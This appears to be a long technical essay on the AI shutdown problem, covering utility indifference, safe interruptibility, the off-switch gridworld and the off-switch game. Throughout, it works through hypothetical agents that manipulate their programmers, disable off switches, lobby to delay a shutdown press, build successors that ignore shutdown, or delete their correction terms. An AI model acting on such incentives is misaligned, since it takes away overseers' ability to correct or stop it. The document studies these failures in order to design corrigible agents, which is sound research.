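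People can take the place of either arm. If the programmers would shut the agent down on hearing news that scores very high under U_N, the agent has an incentive to modify them so that they wouldn't. An agent that cannot reach its button can commit to doing something destructive whenever a result is worse than expected, so that the programmers press the button in exactly those cases.

### Managing the news

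Soares and colleagues thought this resembled a known fault in evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent that follows EDT chooses the action with the highest expected utility *given that it takes that action*, so it counts what its choice indicates about the world as well as what its choice causes. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that this amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent acts to make good news more likely without making the good outcome itself more likely.

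In *Exploiting EDT*, Fallenstein (2014) turned the complaint into a game devised with Soares. The usual example against EDT imagines a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. Fallenstein found this unconvincing for an AI, which would know its own utility function and so would learn nothing from choosing to smoke.

In the replacement, an EDT agent plays the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent's behaviour finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends an e-mail asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. The researcher explains all this in the e-mail. Given the e-mail, paying means there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million,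 while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so the agent pays.

The payment has no effect on the scandal. An agent disposed to refuse loses $150 million with probability 0.004, an average of $600,000. An agent disposed to pay has the same average loss from scandals and also pays $100 million in the other 99.6% of cases, for an average total of about $100.2 million. A commenter noted that an agent that knew of the scheme in advance would send the researcher's e-mails to its spam folder. Fallenstein agreed, and took this as a sign that EDT is unstable when an agent can modify itself.

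Philosophers still argue about which cases show that evidential decision theory (EDT) manages the news. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) agrees with Lewis that it does, but denies that his own example, Newcomb's problem, shows it. The comparison is helpful for the shutdown button even if that dispute is never settled, because the EDT agent conditions on its own payment, the indifferent agent conditions on an unpressed button, and both end up paying for a correlation.

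Soares and colleagues thought this fault might be fixable because the comparison also suggested a remedy. They proposed replacing the conditional question, "How good are the cases in which nobody presses the button?", with a counterfactual one, "How good would things be if the button were to stay unpressed?" If something outside the game jammed the button and left the coin alone, the coin would have an even chance of landing heads with or without the arm, and both actions would score 5. Soares and colleagues left the details to future work, and several people later tried to supply them.

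### The construction machinery

The other game concerns successor agents. An agent starting a construction project must write the software that will control the heavy machinery. It can include a feature that safely halts the machines when somebody presses the shutdown button, or it can leave that feature out.

Suppose the project is worth 100 under U_N with the safe software. Leaving out the halting feature saves an hour of programming and raises the value to 100.1. Under U_S, machines that halt after a press are worth 0, and machines that keep running are worth −1,000,000.

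| | Machines halt | Machines carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, no press | 100 | 100.1 |
| Shutdown score after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction | 100 | 1,000,100.1 |
| Total after a press | 100 | 100.1 |

The agent leaves the feature out because doing so scores 0.1 more whether or not the button is pressed. The correction subtracts whatever the agent expects to get from U_S, so it fully offsets a terrible shutdown score, and would do so even if that score were a thousand times worse. Without the correction, even a 1% chance of a press would give software without the feature a score of about −9,901, against 99 for software with it. The agent would then include the feature, but it would also have the incentives to manipulate its programmers that the correction was supposed to remove.

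Theorem 6 states the general result. If one action yields ε more normal utility than another when nobody presses the button, but δ less shutdown utility when somebody does, the agent takes the first action, however small ε is and however large δ is. The same applies to an agent that acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code, so it won't accept even a slight loss of normal utility to keep its shutdown behaviour intact.

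Soares and colleagues thought this would be harder to fix than the coin game, because indifference depends on compensating the agent for what it loses if it is shut down. They also traced the failure to their own list of requirements. An agent that maximised U_N and expected the button not to be pressed would take the extra 0.1. If the fifth desideratum, "otherwise, maximise U_N", means acting exactly like that agent until the button is pressed, it conflicts with the fourth, which requires successors to obey shutdown commands.

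An agent has to give up some other work to spend time on the halting feature, but the desiderata don't specify whether it should spend an hour or a month. An agent told to do whatever it takes might use up valuable resources verifying and reverifying that it could shut down if asked. Until somebody specifies how much is enough, even a cleverer utility function can't be checked against the desiderata.

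In his companion paper, Armstrong wrote that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but granted that it might still be undesirable. He also pointed out that an indifferent agent has no motive to protect its button and may dismantle it for raw materials, so designers would have to add more active measures.

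After Theorem 6, Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure. But in a footnote to his paper, Armstrong lists subagents built without the value-changing component among the problems with the approach, and hopes a small tweak might resolve them. His mathematics supports the footnote. One of his lemmas shows that the agent is indifferent to actions that affect only how well its *next* goal will go, so on the building site it gives no weight to the million-point penalty. Soares and colleagues' remark would have been correct for the coin and arm examples.

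### Armstrong's wire and a bad bet

Armstrong's version keeps the random event from his 2010 report, but the event now determines whether the shutdown signal passes along a wire. The signal almost always gets through. When it does, the correction gives the agent the utility it would have expected had the signal been blocked.

If the agent builds its arm, the arm presses the button when the coin lands tails. Had the wire blocked the signal, the agent would have carried on in a world where the coin had already landed tails, so its compensation brings its total to 0. Building the arm therefore scores (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5, the same as watching.

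Armstrong had addressed this objection in 2010. A reader proposed buying a lottery ticket and arranging to die if it lost. Armstrong replied that by the time the detonator fired, the ticket would have lost whether or not the explosives went off, and the reader conceded. The lottery trick works in "Corrigibility" because the model there has a button press, which the agent can influence, instead of such a random event.

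By then much of the discussion took place in short posts on an online research forum. *Forum Digest* (2015), an index current to 21 March, eight weeks after the workshop where Soares and colleagues presented their paper, lists 15 posts on corrigibility, indifference and related ideas. Armstrong wrote 12 and Fallenstein wrote three. Most propose a variant or point out a flaw in one, and a few do both. In one of Armstrong's posts, pressing the button gives the agent permission to change its own utility function, plus a small reward for doing so. He argued there that the agent would then manipulate its operators into pressing the button, though only if the manipulation took extremely little effort. Another post suggests defining counterfactuals by a chaotic event that the AI can't influence, which is essentially the wire again. Someone replying to the index already supposed that some of the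 older ideas had been superseded.

Fallenstein concedes in one post that Armstrong's version escapes the published counterexample, as long as the agent cannot influence the random event. If it can, the trick works again. The agent makes sure somebody presses the button and rigs the wire to let the signal through unless its lottery ticket wins. Yudkowsky called this apparent power over luck an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels.

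Fallenstein then showed that the design fails even if the assumption is granted. In the wire version, the agent chooses its first action as if a signal would certainly be blocked, although it will almost certainly get through. An agent that acts on probabilities so different from everyone else's can be persuaded to take a terrible bet. Suppose the agent has $1 million, cares only about money, and knows that the wire blocks one signal in a million. It offers a businessperson a deal in which it will make sure that somebody presses its button. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over its $1 million, and if the wire blocks the signal, it receives $10 million. On average the deal leaves the agent with $11, but the agent values it at $11 million and goes ahead. Fallenstein made the chance of a blocked signal one in 10^100, which makes the bet even worse. The agent has also arranged for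 its own button to be pressed, which the third desideratum was meant to rule out.

Fallenstein tried one more formula, which avoids conditioning on a press that might have zero probability, and found that the resulting agent would offer the same deal.

### Would any other utility function do better?

After the shutdown button is pressed, the corrected utility is the shutdown utility plus the correction term. The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether the trouble was specific to adding the two functions, or whether every way of combining them, including non-linear ones, would have the same consequences. Fallenstein answered in another of the indexed posts that the question is either trivial or underspecified.

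Finding a utility function that makes an agent "maximise U_N before a press and U_S after it" is trivial if the phrase has the meaning it has in "Corrigibility". The agent's first action is then the one with the highest normal utility given no press, and it picks its second action by whichever function applies, which settles what it does in every possible situation. Many different utility functions produce this behaviour, but in the coin game all of them must rank the arm at 10 above watching at 5. That ranking is part of what "maximise U_N before a press" means on this reading, so changing the formula cannot avoid it.

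Alternatively, one can give the phrase another meaning, as Armstrong's version does. But then someone has to decide which meanings are acceptable, and Fallenstein pointed out that no theorem can settle that.

A later forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, sets out two conditions that make earlier requirements exact. The "sane pure bets" condition is one way to formalize the fifth desideratum. It requires that if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility. The "weak indifference" condition is one way to formalize the ban on incentives to cause or prevent a press. It requires that if one action is better than another both given a press and given no press, the agent prefers it, regardless of how either action affects the odds of a press.

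The proof is a game with four actions. The original story involves two countries at war and a courier who carries bets, but a commenter restated it in terms of shutdown. In that version, the agent can look dangerous, which makes people likely to press the shutdown button, or look safe. It can also set up its work to succeed if it keeps running, or to succeed if it has to stop.

| Action | Value if no press | Value if press | Chance of press | Average |
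|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look dangerous, bet on running | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Look dangerous, bet on stopping | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Look safe, bet on stopping | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Look safe, bet on running | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

An agent that looks dangerous should bet on stopping rather than running, since 0.8 beats 0.1 and the chance of a press is the same. By weak indifference, looking safe while betting on stopping is better still, because it is worth 0.1 more with or without a press. An agent that looks safe should bet on running, again because 0.8 beats 0.1. Looking dangerous while betting on running is worth another 0.1 in both cases, so the agent should prefer it, but the first comparison ranked it below looking dangerous while betting on stopping. Any agent that satisfies both conditions therefore has circular preferences, whether or not its designer combined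 the utility functions linearly.

The corrected agent of 2015 avoids the circle by giving up sensible betting. It considers only the payoffs in the no-press column, so it chooses to look dangerous and bets that it will keep running, which earns it 0.1 on average. In the post's starker example, the agent will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses its button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely and the bet doesn't affect whether the button is pressed.

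The same commenter argued that the sane pure bets condition was wrong, and gave the example of an AI whose goal is to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies, or it can release a virus that makes people smarter and also makes them love the AI too much ever to shut it down. Suppose the chance that anyone presses the shutdown button is practically zero either way. The virus works faster, so the condition favours it. The commenter concluded that a solution needed counterfactuals, since the virus *causes* the button to stay unpressed in a way that the studies do not.

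### Which faults had a hidden assumption

The coin and the arm fit Lakatos's pattern well. Armstrong's 2010 proof relied on a random event that the agent could not influence. The 2015 model replaced that event with a button press, and the game exploits the substitution. Restoring the assumption as an explicit condition rules out the counterexample, much as the teacher's condition about stretching a surface flat rules out the hollow cube. The condition has a drawback, though. The wire bases the agent's compensation on a world in which a shutdown has just failed, and as *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* points out, people in that world would be panicking and trying to shut the AI down again.

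The bad bet, by contrast, breaks no step of Armstrong's proof. He had proved that his agent makes the same decisions however likely the signal is to get through. Such an agent must accept a bet on the signal at any odds, so the bet is a consequence of the theorem. Theorem 6 is likewise a consequence of Theorem 4. In both cases the design does what its author proved it would do, and the game shows that people don't want that behaviour. Adding a lemma can't fix this, so the designers must either accept the behaviour, as Armstrong was half inclined to, or change what they ask for.

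In 2015 nobody had settled how to change the list of five desiderata. Researchers kept using it with its conflict unresolved, and Nayebi (2026) still paraphrases it as the definition of corrigibility.

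## Repairs to indifference, 2016–2021

In the coin game, the 2015 correction term overcompensates the agent when the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. The simplest repair is to calculate the compensation later, using everything the agent has observed up to and including the press.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, gave a general formula for this. When an agent switches from an old goal R to a new goal R′, it receives a one-off corrective reward:

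C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

Here h is the history the agent has observed so far. V*(R, h) is the most it could expect under the old goal from that point, and V(R′, h) is what it expects under the new one.

Suppose again that shutting down is worth 1. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the old goal is worth 0, so C is 0 − 1 = −1 and the agent ends up with 1 − 1 = 0. Building the arm therefore scores (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5, the same as watching. If building it uses up 4 units, the score drops to 1, so the agent watches. The agent also gains nothing by removing an arm that presses the button on heads, because leaving it in place scores 5 too.

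The 2015 formula relied on an unstated assumption that the cases in which nobody presses the button are representative of what a press interrupts. The arm makes that assumption false, but the new formula doesn't depend on it. The new formula still depends on how normal work would go if the agent carried on after people had pressed the button, so it is open to the same objection as Armstrong's wire, that those people would be panicking.

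Koen Holtman tested both formulas in a simulated car factory in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020). The agent can gamble one step's production, building 20 cars instead of 10 if it wins and none if it loses, and an arm presses its button after a loss. The agent gambled even at a 30% chance of winning under the 2015 formula, but refused whenever the chance was below 50% if compensation was based on the current state. It still took the bet above 50%, because the arm came with it at no extra cost. Holtman counted this as a breach of the third desideratum, which forbids an incentive to cause a button press, and suggested making arms expensive and offering the same bet without one.

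### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

The agents in these games know the rules and the odds from the start, but a reinforcement learning agent has to estimate what its actions are worth from the rewards it receives. Interruptions can therefore mislead it simply by being part of the data it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, a trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

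Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as something the agent does, rather than something that happens to it. When somebody presses the button, a fixed "interruption policy" overrides the agent's choice of action, for example by making it stop or step back from a cliff. A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias. More exactly, if nobody will interrupt the agent again after a long history of interruptions, the value of its behaviour from then on must approach that of the best possible uninterrupted behaviour. This must hold for any interruption policy and any rule about when to interrupt.

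Under the definition, the agent obeys a button press only with some probability, which may start low but must rise towards 1. If it always obeyed in some situation, it might never learn what its other actions there lead to. This makes the button unreliable at first, which is awkward because that is when the agent is least experienced.

A small game shows why it isn't enough for an agent to learn to do its task well with interruptions included. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. In state 1, the agent can stay put and earn 0.9, or move to state 2 and earn 1. In state 2, it can earn 1 at each step, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying is worth 1.8. But if interruptions occur on at least half of the visits to state 2, moving is worth at most 1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 1.75. An agent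 that maximises the reward it collects therefore stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

Whether a learner does this can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table of what each action is worth in each state. After each step, both move the estimate for the last action towards the reward it earned plus the discounted value of what comes next. For that value, Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes.

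Suppose the agent has just moved to state 2 and an interruption forces the action that earns 0. If all later steps earn 1, the best action there is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 0 + (0.5 × 2) = 1. Q-learning still values the move at 1 + (0.5 × 2) = 2, while Sarsa values it at 1 + (0.5 × 1) = 1.5. If interruptions occur on half the visits, Sarsa's estimate averages 1.75, which is below the 1.8 for staying, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid state 2.

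Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it follows. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates on an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one forced by the interruption. Armstrong and O'Rourke later showed that this change amounts to adding a corrective reward. In the example, adding 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 to Sarsa's estimate of 1.5 brings it back to 2.

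These proofs identify the assumption that Sarsa violates, which is that forced actions don't affect what the agent learns. They also require a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often, so they don't cover a robot that can permanently break its button. To go beyond these environments, Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that no computer could run but that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

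"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) left open whether every learning algorithm could easily be made safely interruptible. It also raised a problem with scheduled interruptions. If somebody switches a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand. But a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it doesn't prepare. The corrected agent of 2015 didn't prepare for interruptions either, for the same reason.

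In the wiki entry *Interruptibility* (2017), Yudkowsky classed interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility. This is about right, since interruptibility covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed a rival method that moves an interrupted agent into a simulation where it believes it is still earning rewards. Armstrong had rejected a similar use of false beliefs in 2010.

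### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for learning agents, built at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. One of them presents the off-switch problem as a maze. A robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The short route goes through a corridor tile that, half the time, freezes the robot until the episode ends at step 100. A detour takes the robot over a button that disables the freezing.

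The short route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment. The robot therefore scores 50 − 8 = 42 on the short route if it doesn't freeze and −100 if it does, an average of −29. The detour always scores 38, so a robot that maximises its reward will disable the switch.

Leike and colleagues measured safety with a second score, hidden from the robot, that counts only the episodes without an interruption. The short route scores higher on this measure, 42 to 38. They admitted that the score measures safe interruptibility imperfectly, since it can fail if the robot knows in advance whether it will freeze.

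"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two programs for a million steps each, using 20 random seeds and dropping the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy learner, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy learner based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the 2016 theorem predicted, but only after a small change to the code. When the corridor tile overrode the robot's move, Rainbow had to learn from the move the robot made, not the one Rainbow had proposed.

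Another of the environments shows that off-policy learning has a disadvantage, because the property that stops a learner from reacting to interruptions also stops it from allowing for its own random moves. A robot can pick up gold worth 50, and on the way it can drink whisky worth 5, which makes 90% of its later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values the rest of the route as if the robot could still walk straight to the gold. With Sarsa's update rule, the same program learned to walk around the whisky.

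Leike and colleagues warned that tests like these can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Researchers still use them, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the off-switch maze among its tests.

### The wristband robot

The robot in Armstrong and O'Rourke works at a concert venue where half the customers are too young to drink. At the door, it can give a customer an "18 and over" wristband, refuse to give one, or ask for ID. It loses 1 point for asking, because this bothers the customer. Two-thirds of customers can be classified correctly by appearance. A person checks 1% of customers afterwards, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving a customer who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving one who doesn't.

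Each job is harmless by itself. If the robot cares only about the door, it judges customers by their looks, and if it cares only about the bar, it serves the people with wristbands. But if the two rewards are added together, the robot gives everyone a wristband. It then incurs a fine for 1 customer in 200 and sells a drink to all the others, so it expects 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100 per customer. If it judged customers by their looks, half of them would end up with wristbands and the fines would average 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300, so it would expect 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300. Checking every ID would score 1/2 − 1 = −1/2.

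The fault lies in making a reward depend on something the agent can influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after any history, its probability doesn't depend on what the agent does next, and riggable otherwise. The toss in the coin game is unriggable, while the button press and the wristband are riggable. Armstrong's 2010 proof had relied on a random event that the AI couldn't influence, and this definition makes that feature a condition that anyone can check in other designs.

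Armstrong and O'Rourke offered several ways to meet the condition or do without it, and proved that under each of them the robot goes by looks. Working out the expected scores per customer shows how the preference flips:

| How the robot is rewarded | Wristbands by looks | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards added together | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| Policy counterfactual | 0.167 | 0.163 |
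| Causal counterfactual | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Corrective reward | −0.0033 | −0.0050 |

The policy counterfactual replaces the real wristband with a hypothetical one. The bar reward now depends on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID, which means it depends on whether the customer is an adult. Giving a teenager a wristband doesn't change that. The robot never has to check the IDs, but the designer has to choose a suitable default policy and the robot needs a good enough model to work out that policy's results. The method also takes real control away from people. With a shutdown button, the agent's goal would depend on whether people would have pressed the button if the agent had followed the default policy, and a real press would matter only as evidence of whether they would have.

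Under the causal counterfactual, the real wristband still determines the robot's reward, but drinks count only for the 1% of customers whom a person checks. Those customers end up with the correct wristband whatever the robot did at the door, so it can't increase its reward at the bar by cheating there. At the bar, it can't tell which of the customers with wristbands a person has checked, so it serves them all. For this to work, the designer needs unriggable events that guarantee the presence or absence of a wristband, that don't affect the size of the rewards, and that the robot can never rule out. The random ID check plays the same role as the blocked signal in Armstrong's wire example.

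A related method counts *all* the rewards only when a person checks, which makes the robot act as if someone checked every customer. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent that disregards an event in this way will bet against it at any odds. Fallenstein had used the same weakness to sell Armstrong's earlier agent a terrible bet.

With the corrective reward, the robot pursues only its goal at the door until it finishes there, then switches to its goal at the bar. At the switch, the formula subtracts the reward the robot expects to earn at the bar. A customer with a wristband is worth 1 point there, and the correction subtracts that point, so only the fines affect what the robot does at the door. This method requires an agent that can estimate its expected reward under both goals and a correction that stays in place, but it doesn't require an unriggable event.

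The correction may not stay in place, because an agent would expect to neither gain nor lose by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent has a small incentive to keep the correction. They thought the agent would probably still behave properly. In the wristband game, though, giving everyone a wristband raises the robot's bar earnings by 0.495 and its fines by only 1/600, so a robot that keeps more than about 0.34% of its bar earnings goes back to doing that.

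### Holtman's car factory

Holtman developed a simulator, a model of the agent and a set of proofs at the same time, and used each to correct the others. The simulated factory runs for 25 steps and can build ten cars in each. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 to the agent and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people turn against petrol cars and press a button that makes each new one worth −2. The agent can also build nine cars in a step and spend the remaining resources lobbying for an earlier or later press. It knows the physics of its world perfectly from the start and searches every possible future, which is easy in a world this small.

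Without a correction, the agent lobbies for delay because each extra step before the press is worth 20 instead of 10, while a round of lobbying means building one fewer petrol car, a loss of 2. With enough influence, the agent puts off the press until the factory closes. Raising the value of an electric car after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying, but at 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. When Holtman added compensation calculated from the current state, the agent built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards, however much influence it had.

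The 2015 formula is undefined when a press is certain, and in the simulator the agent could often predict one with certainty. Dropping the formula's conditions about whether a press occurs didn't help much. The modified formula revalued the nine petrol cars built just before the press, at +18 under the old goal and −18 under the new one, which gave the agent a bonus of 36 when the press came. Because earlier rewards counted for more, the agent lobbied for an early press when it had enough influence.

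Holtman's proofs exposed a different problem, because he couldn't complete them without assuming that the rest of the world treats the agent identically whichever reward function it carries. He found that if this is false, the agent can increase its correction by using a device that inspects its computer. Suppose that, at the press, the remaining petrol work is worth 100 and the remaining electric work 60. The correction is 100 − 60 = 40, which brings the agent's total to 100. The 60 is calculated for a hypothetical agent that carries only the post-press reward function, whereas the real agent carries a combined function that includes the correction. The device wrecks the electric production line if it finds only the post-press function in the computer, so it goes off in the hypothetical case but never in reality. If that lowers the 60 to 10, the correction rises to 90 and the real agent's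 total to 150.

Holtman called this virtual self-sabotage. In the simulator, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an early button press to benefit from it. He repaired the formula so that the imagined agents physically carry the same function as the real one, which leaves the device no difference to detect. The new proof needs one condition instead of three. Lakatos's pupils mostly find a counterexample and then look for the faulty lemma, whereas here the lemma came first and led to the game. The redesigned agent no longer needs that lemma.

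### Non-hostile universes

The remaining condition is that the agent can always preserve its reward function without giving up any utility. Holtman calls universes that allow this non-hostile, and describes two that don't. In one, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring, which no design could survive. In the other, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it will delete its correction term. The agent refuses an offer of four cars but accepts six, and starts lobbying once the term is deleted.

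With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent must now gain just over 5,000 cars for a change to be worthwhile. But the penalty also makes the agent easy to blackmail. If an attacker threatens to alter the function unless the agent hands over two cars, worth 4, the agent will comply if it thinks there is more than a 0.04% chance that the threat is real. Holtman also warned that if the penalty is too high, the agent will devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites.

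This condition comes from the step in the proof that lets Holtman ignore every future in which the agent has lost its reward function, so in form it is lemma-incorporation. But an engineer can't check in advance that it holds in a world full of people who might offer bribes, so in practice it works more like Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra.

Holtman's treatment of the button itself is plainer exception-barring, because the proofs cover only the desiderata about obeying a press and otherwise doing normal work. The agent remains free to disable or press its own button if that helps production. In the simulator, it left the button alone when tampering reduced a step's output by 1%, was indifferent when tampering made no difference, and tampered when that increased output by 1%. Holtman proposes building buttons so that tampering reduces output, for example by having the agent stop unless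 it keeps receiving messages signed with a secret key. This is sensible engineering, but it restricts the claim to agents that lose output by tampering, and the fixed shutdown reward had the same weakness.

### Changing goals and learning agents

A second paper, Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), replaces the button with an input terminal. The agent has a permanent "container" reward function, which refers to a "payload" function that authorised people can replace as often as they like. Whenever they do, a balancing term compensates the agent for the difference. Holtman proved that the agent always acts as if its current payload will never change and that, if the terminal is suitably shielded, it is indifferent to who controls future updates. The agent therefore won't try to stop people from making a bad update.

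The same paper wraps this layer around a machine learning system. An agent that learns from experience to predict the results of its actions replaces the omniscient agent of the car factory. Holtman claims that the proved properties hold from the moment this agent starts running, before it has learned anything. This is possible because the proofs compare the agent's actions with those another agent would take using the same predictions, so the predictions have to be consistent but needn't be accurate. Accuracy still matters for safety. The earlier paper points out that an agent with a flawed model will seek out actions whose value the model overestimates, unless it penalizes uncertain predictions. Such an agent might also build a self-sabotage device that could never work, because its model wrongly predicts that the device would work. In 2021 Holtman took up a broader approach, counterfactual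 planning, which redesigns the whole agent instead of adding balancing terms to its reward function.

### Paying to keep successors correctable

Theorem 6 shows that the 2015 agent won't give up any normal utility to ensure that its successors obey a shutdown command. Holtman attributed this partly to the 2015 model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. In his own model, the function is stored in the agent's computer, and actions can change it.

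This matters when the agent considers modifying itself. Suppose normal work is worth 100 at the time of a press, and an intact agent would then earn 60 under the post-press goal. An agent with a damaged post-press goal would earn only 45, as measured by the original post-press goal. The formula still subtracts 60, so the total after a press is 45 + 100 − 60 = 85 instead of 100. If the chance of a press is 20%, the agent will give up as much as 0.2 × 15 = 3 units of normal utility to avoid the damage. The 2015 formula would have subtracted 45, leaving the total at 100 and the agent with no incentive to avoid the damage.

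An unstoppable assembly line, however, is a separate machine in the agent's surroundings, so it lowers the agent's earnings and those of the intact agent in the formula by the same amount, and the two losses cancel. When Holtman gave his corrected agent a choice between a second petrol-car line that would halt on command and one that wouldn't, at the same price, the agent was indifferent.

One of the two remedies he tried was to apply only 90% of the correction, so that the agent's decisions before a press gave some weight to what would happen after it. The agent then built the line that halts, but it also lobbied a little to delay the press. Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion of a small stake in the new goal has the same drawback.

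The other remedy enforces a sixth desideratum, which Holtman added to the five from 2015 (obey a press, don't prevent one, don't cause one, build only successors that obey, and otherwise do the normal work). The sixth requires the agent to have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for its shutdown behaviour to be at least minimally successful. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 whenever the value the agent could achieve after a press falls below a threshold, set at 5 in the simulations. The penalty applies in the imagined futures as well as the real one, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With the penalty, the agent sacrificed one petrol car to protect its ability to build electric ones, and it chose the line that halts.

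In the 2015 building-site example, this agent would accept a loss of 0.1 to install the halting feature, since leaving it out would lose 10,000. But this incentive depends on two numbers that the designer picks by hand, and it ends at the threshold, so a successor that is harder to stop incurs no penalty if the value after a press stays above 5. Harm that the post-press goal doesn't measure also incurs no penalty. For example, if the second line makes only petrol engines, it never produces a complete petrol car, so none of the agents has any incentive to make sure that the line can be stopped.

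For such cases, Holtman assumed that an advanced agent would want to keep control of its subagents anyway, in case its own plans changed. With that assumption and the restrictions on the universe and the button, he concluded that his agent met all six desiderata, which others later disputed. He also reported that an agent can meet all six and still lobby for other reasons. His second paper still lists subagents without a stop button as a concern.

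## The off-switch game and the assumptions it needs, 2016–2025

In the earlier games, each agent has a specified goal, and the designer tries to stop that goal from giving the agent a reason to interfere with its button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot learns something about its own goal.

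The game belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), or assistance games, in which a robot works out what a person wants by watching and interacting with them. Stuart Russell, a UC Berkeley computer scientist and one of the game's four authors, later presented the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

### The game and its theorem

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can

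1. act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U;
2. switch itself off, which is worth 0;
3. defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0).

The robot and the human get the same payoff. A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0. The same must hold on average, so

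E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The extra 4 over acting is the expected loss the human prevents.

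The argument depends on the human pressing the switch because U is negative. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their robot, which prefers to keep the switch working, with an agent built using utility indifference, which at best has no preference about its off switch.

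### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This falls to 2, the value of acting, when e is 0.4, so the robot stops deferring to a human who errs more than 40% of the time.

The robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts is also 40%. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only if the human's error rate, e, is below its own chance of being wrong. A robot that thinks its action is good with probability p (at least one half) expects 10 × (2p − 1) from acting and 10 × (p − e) from deferring, so it defers when e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure therefore defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no doubt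 defers only to a perfectly rational human.

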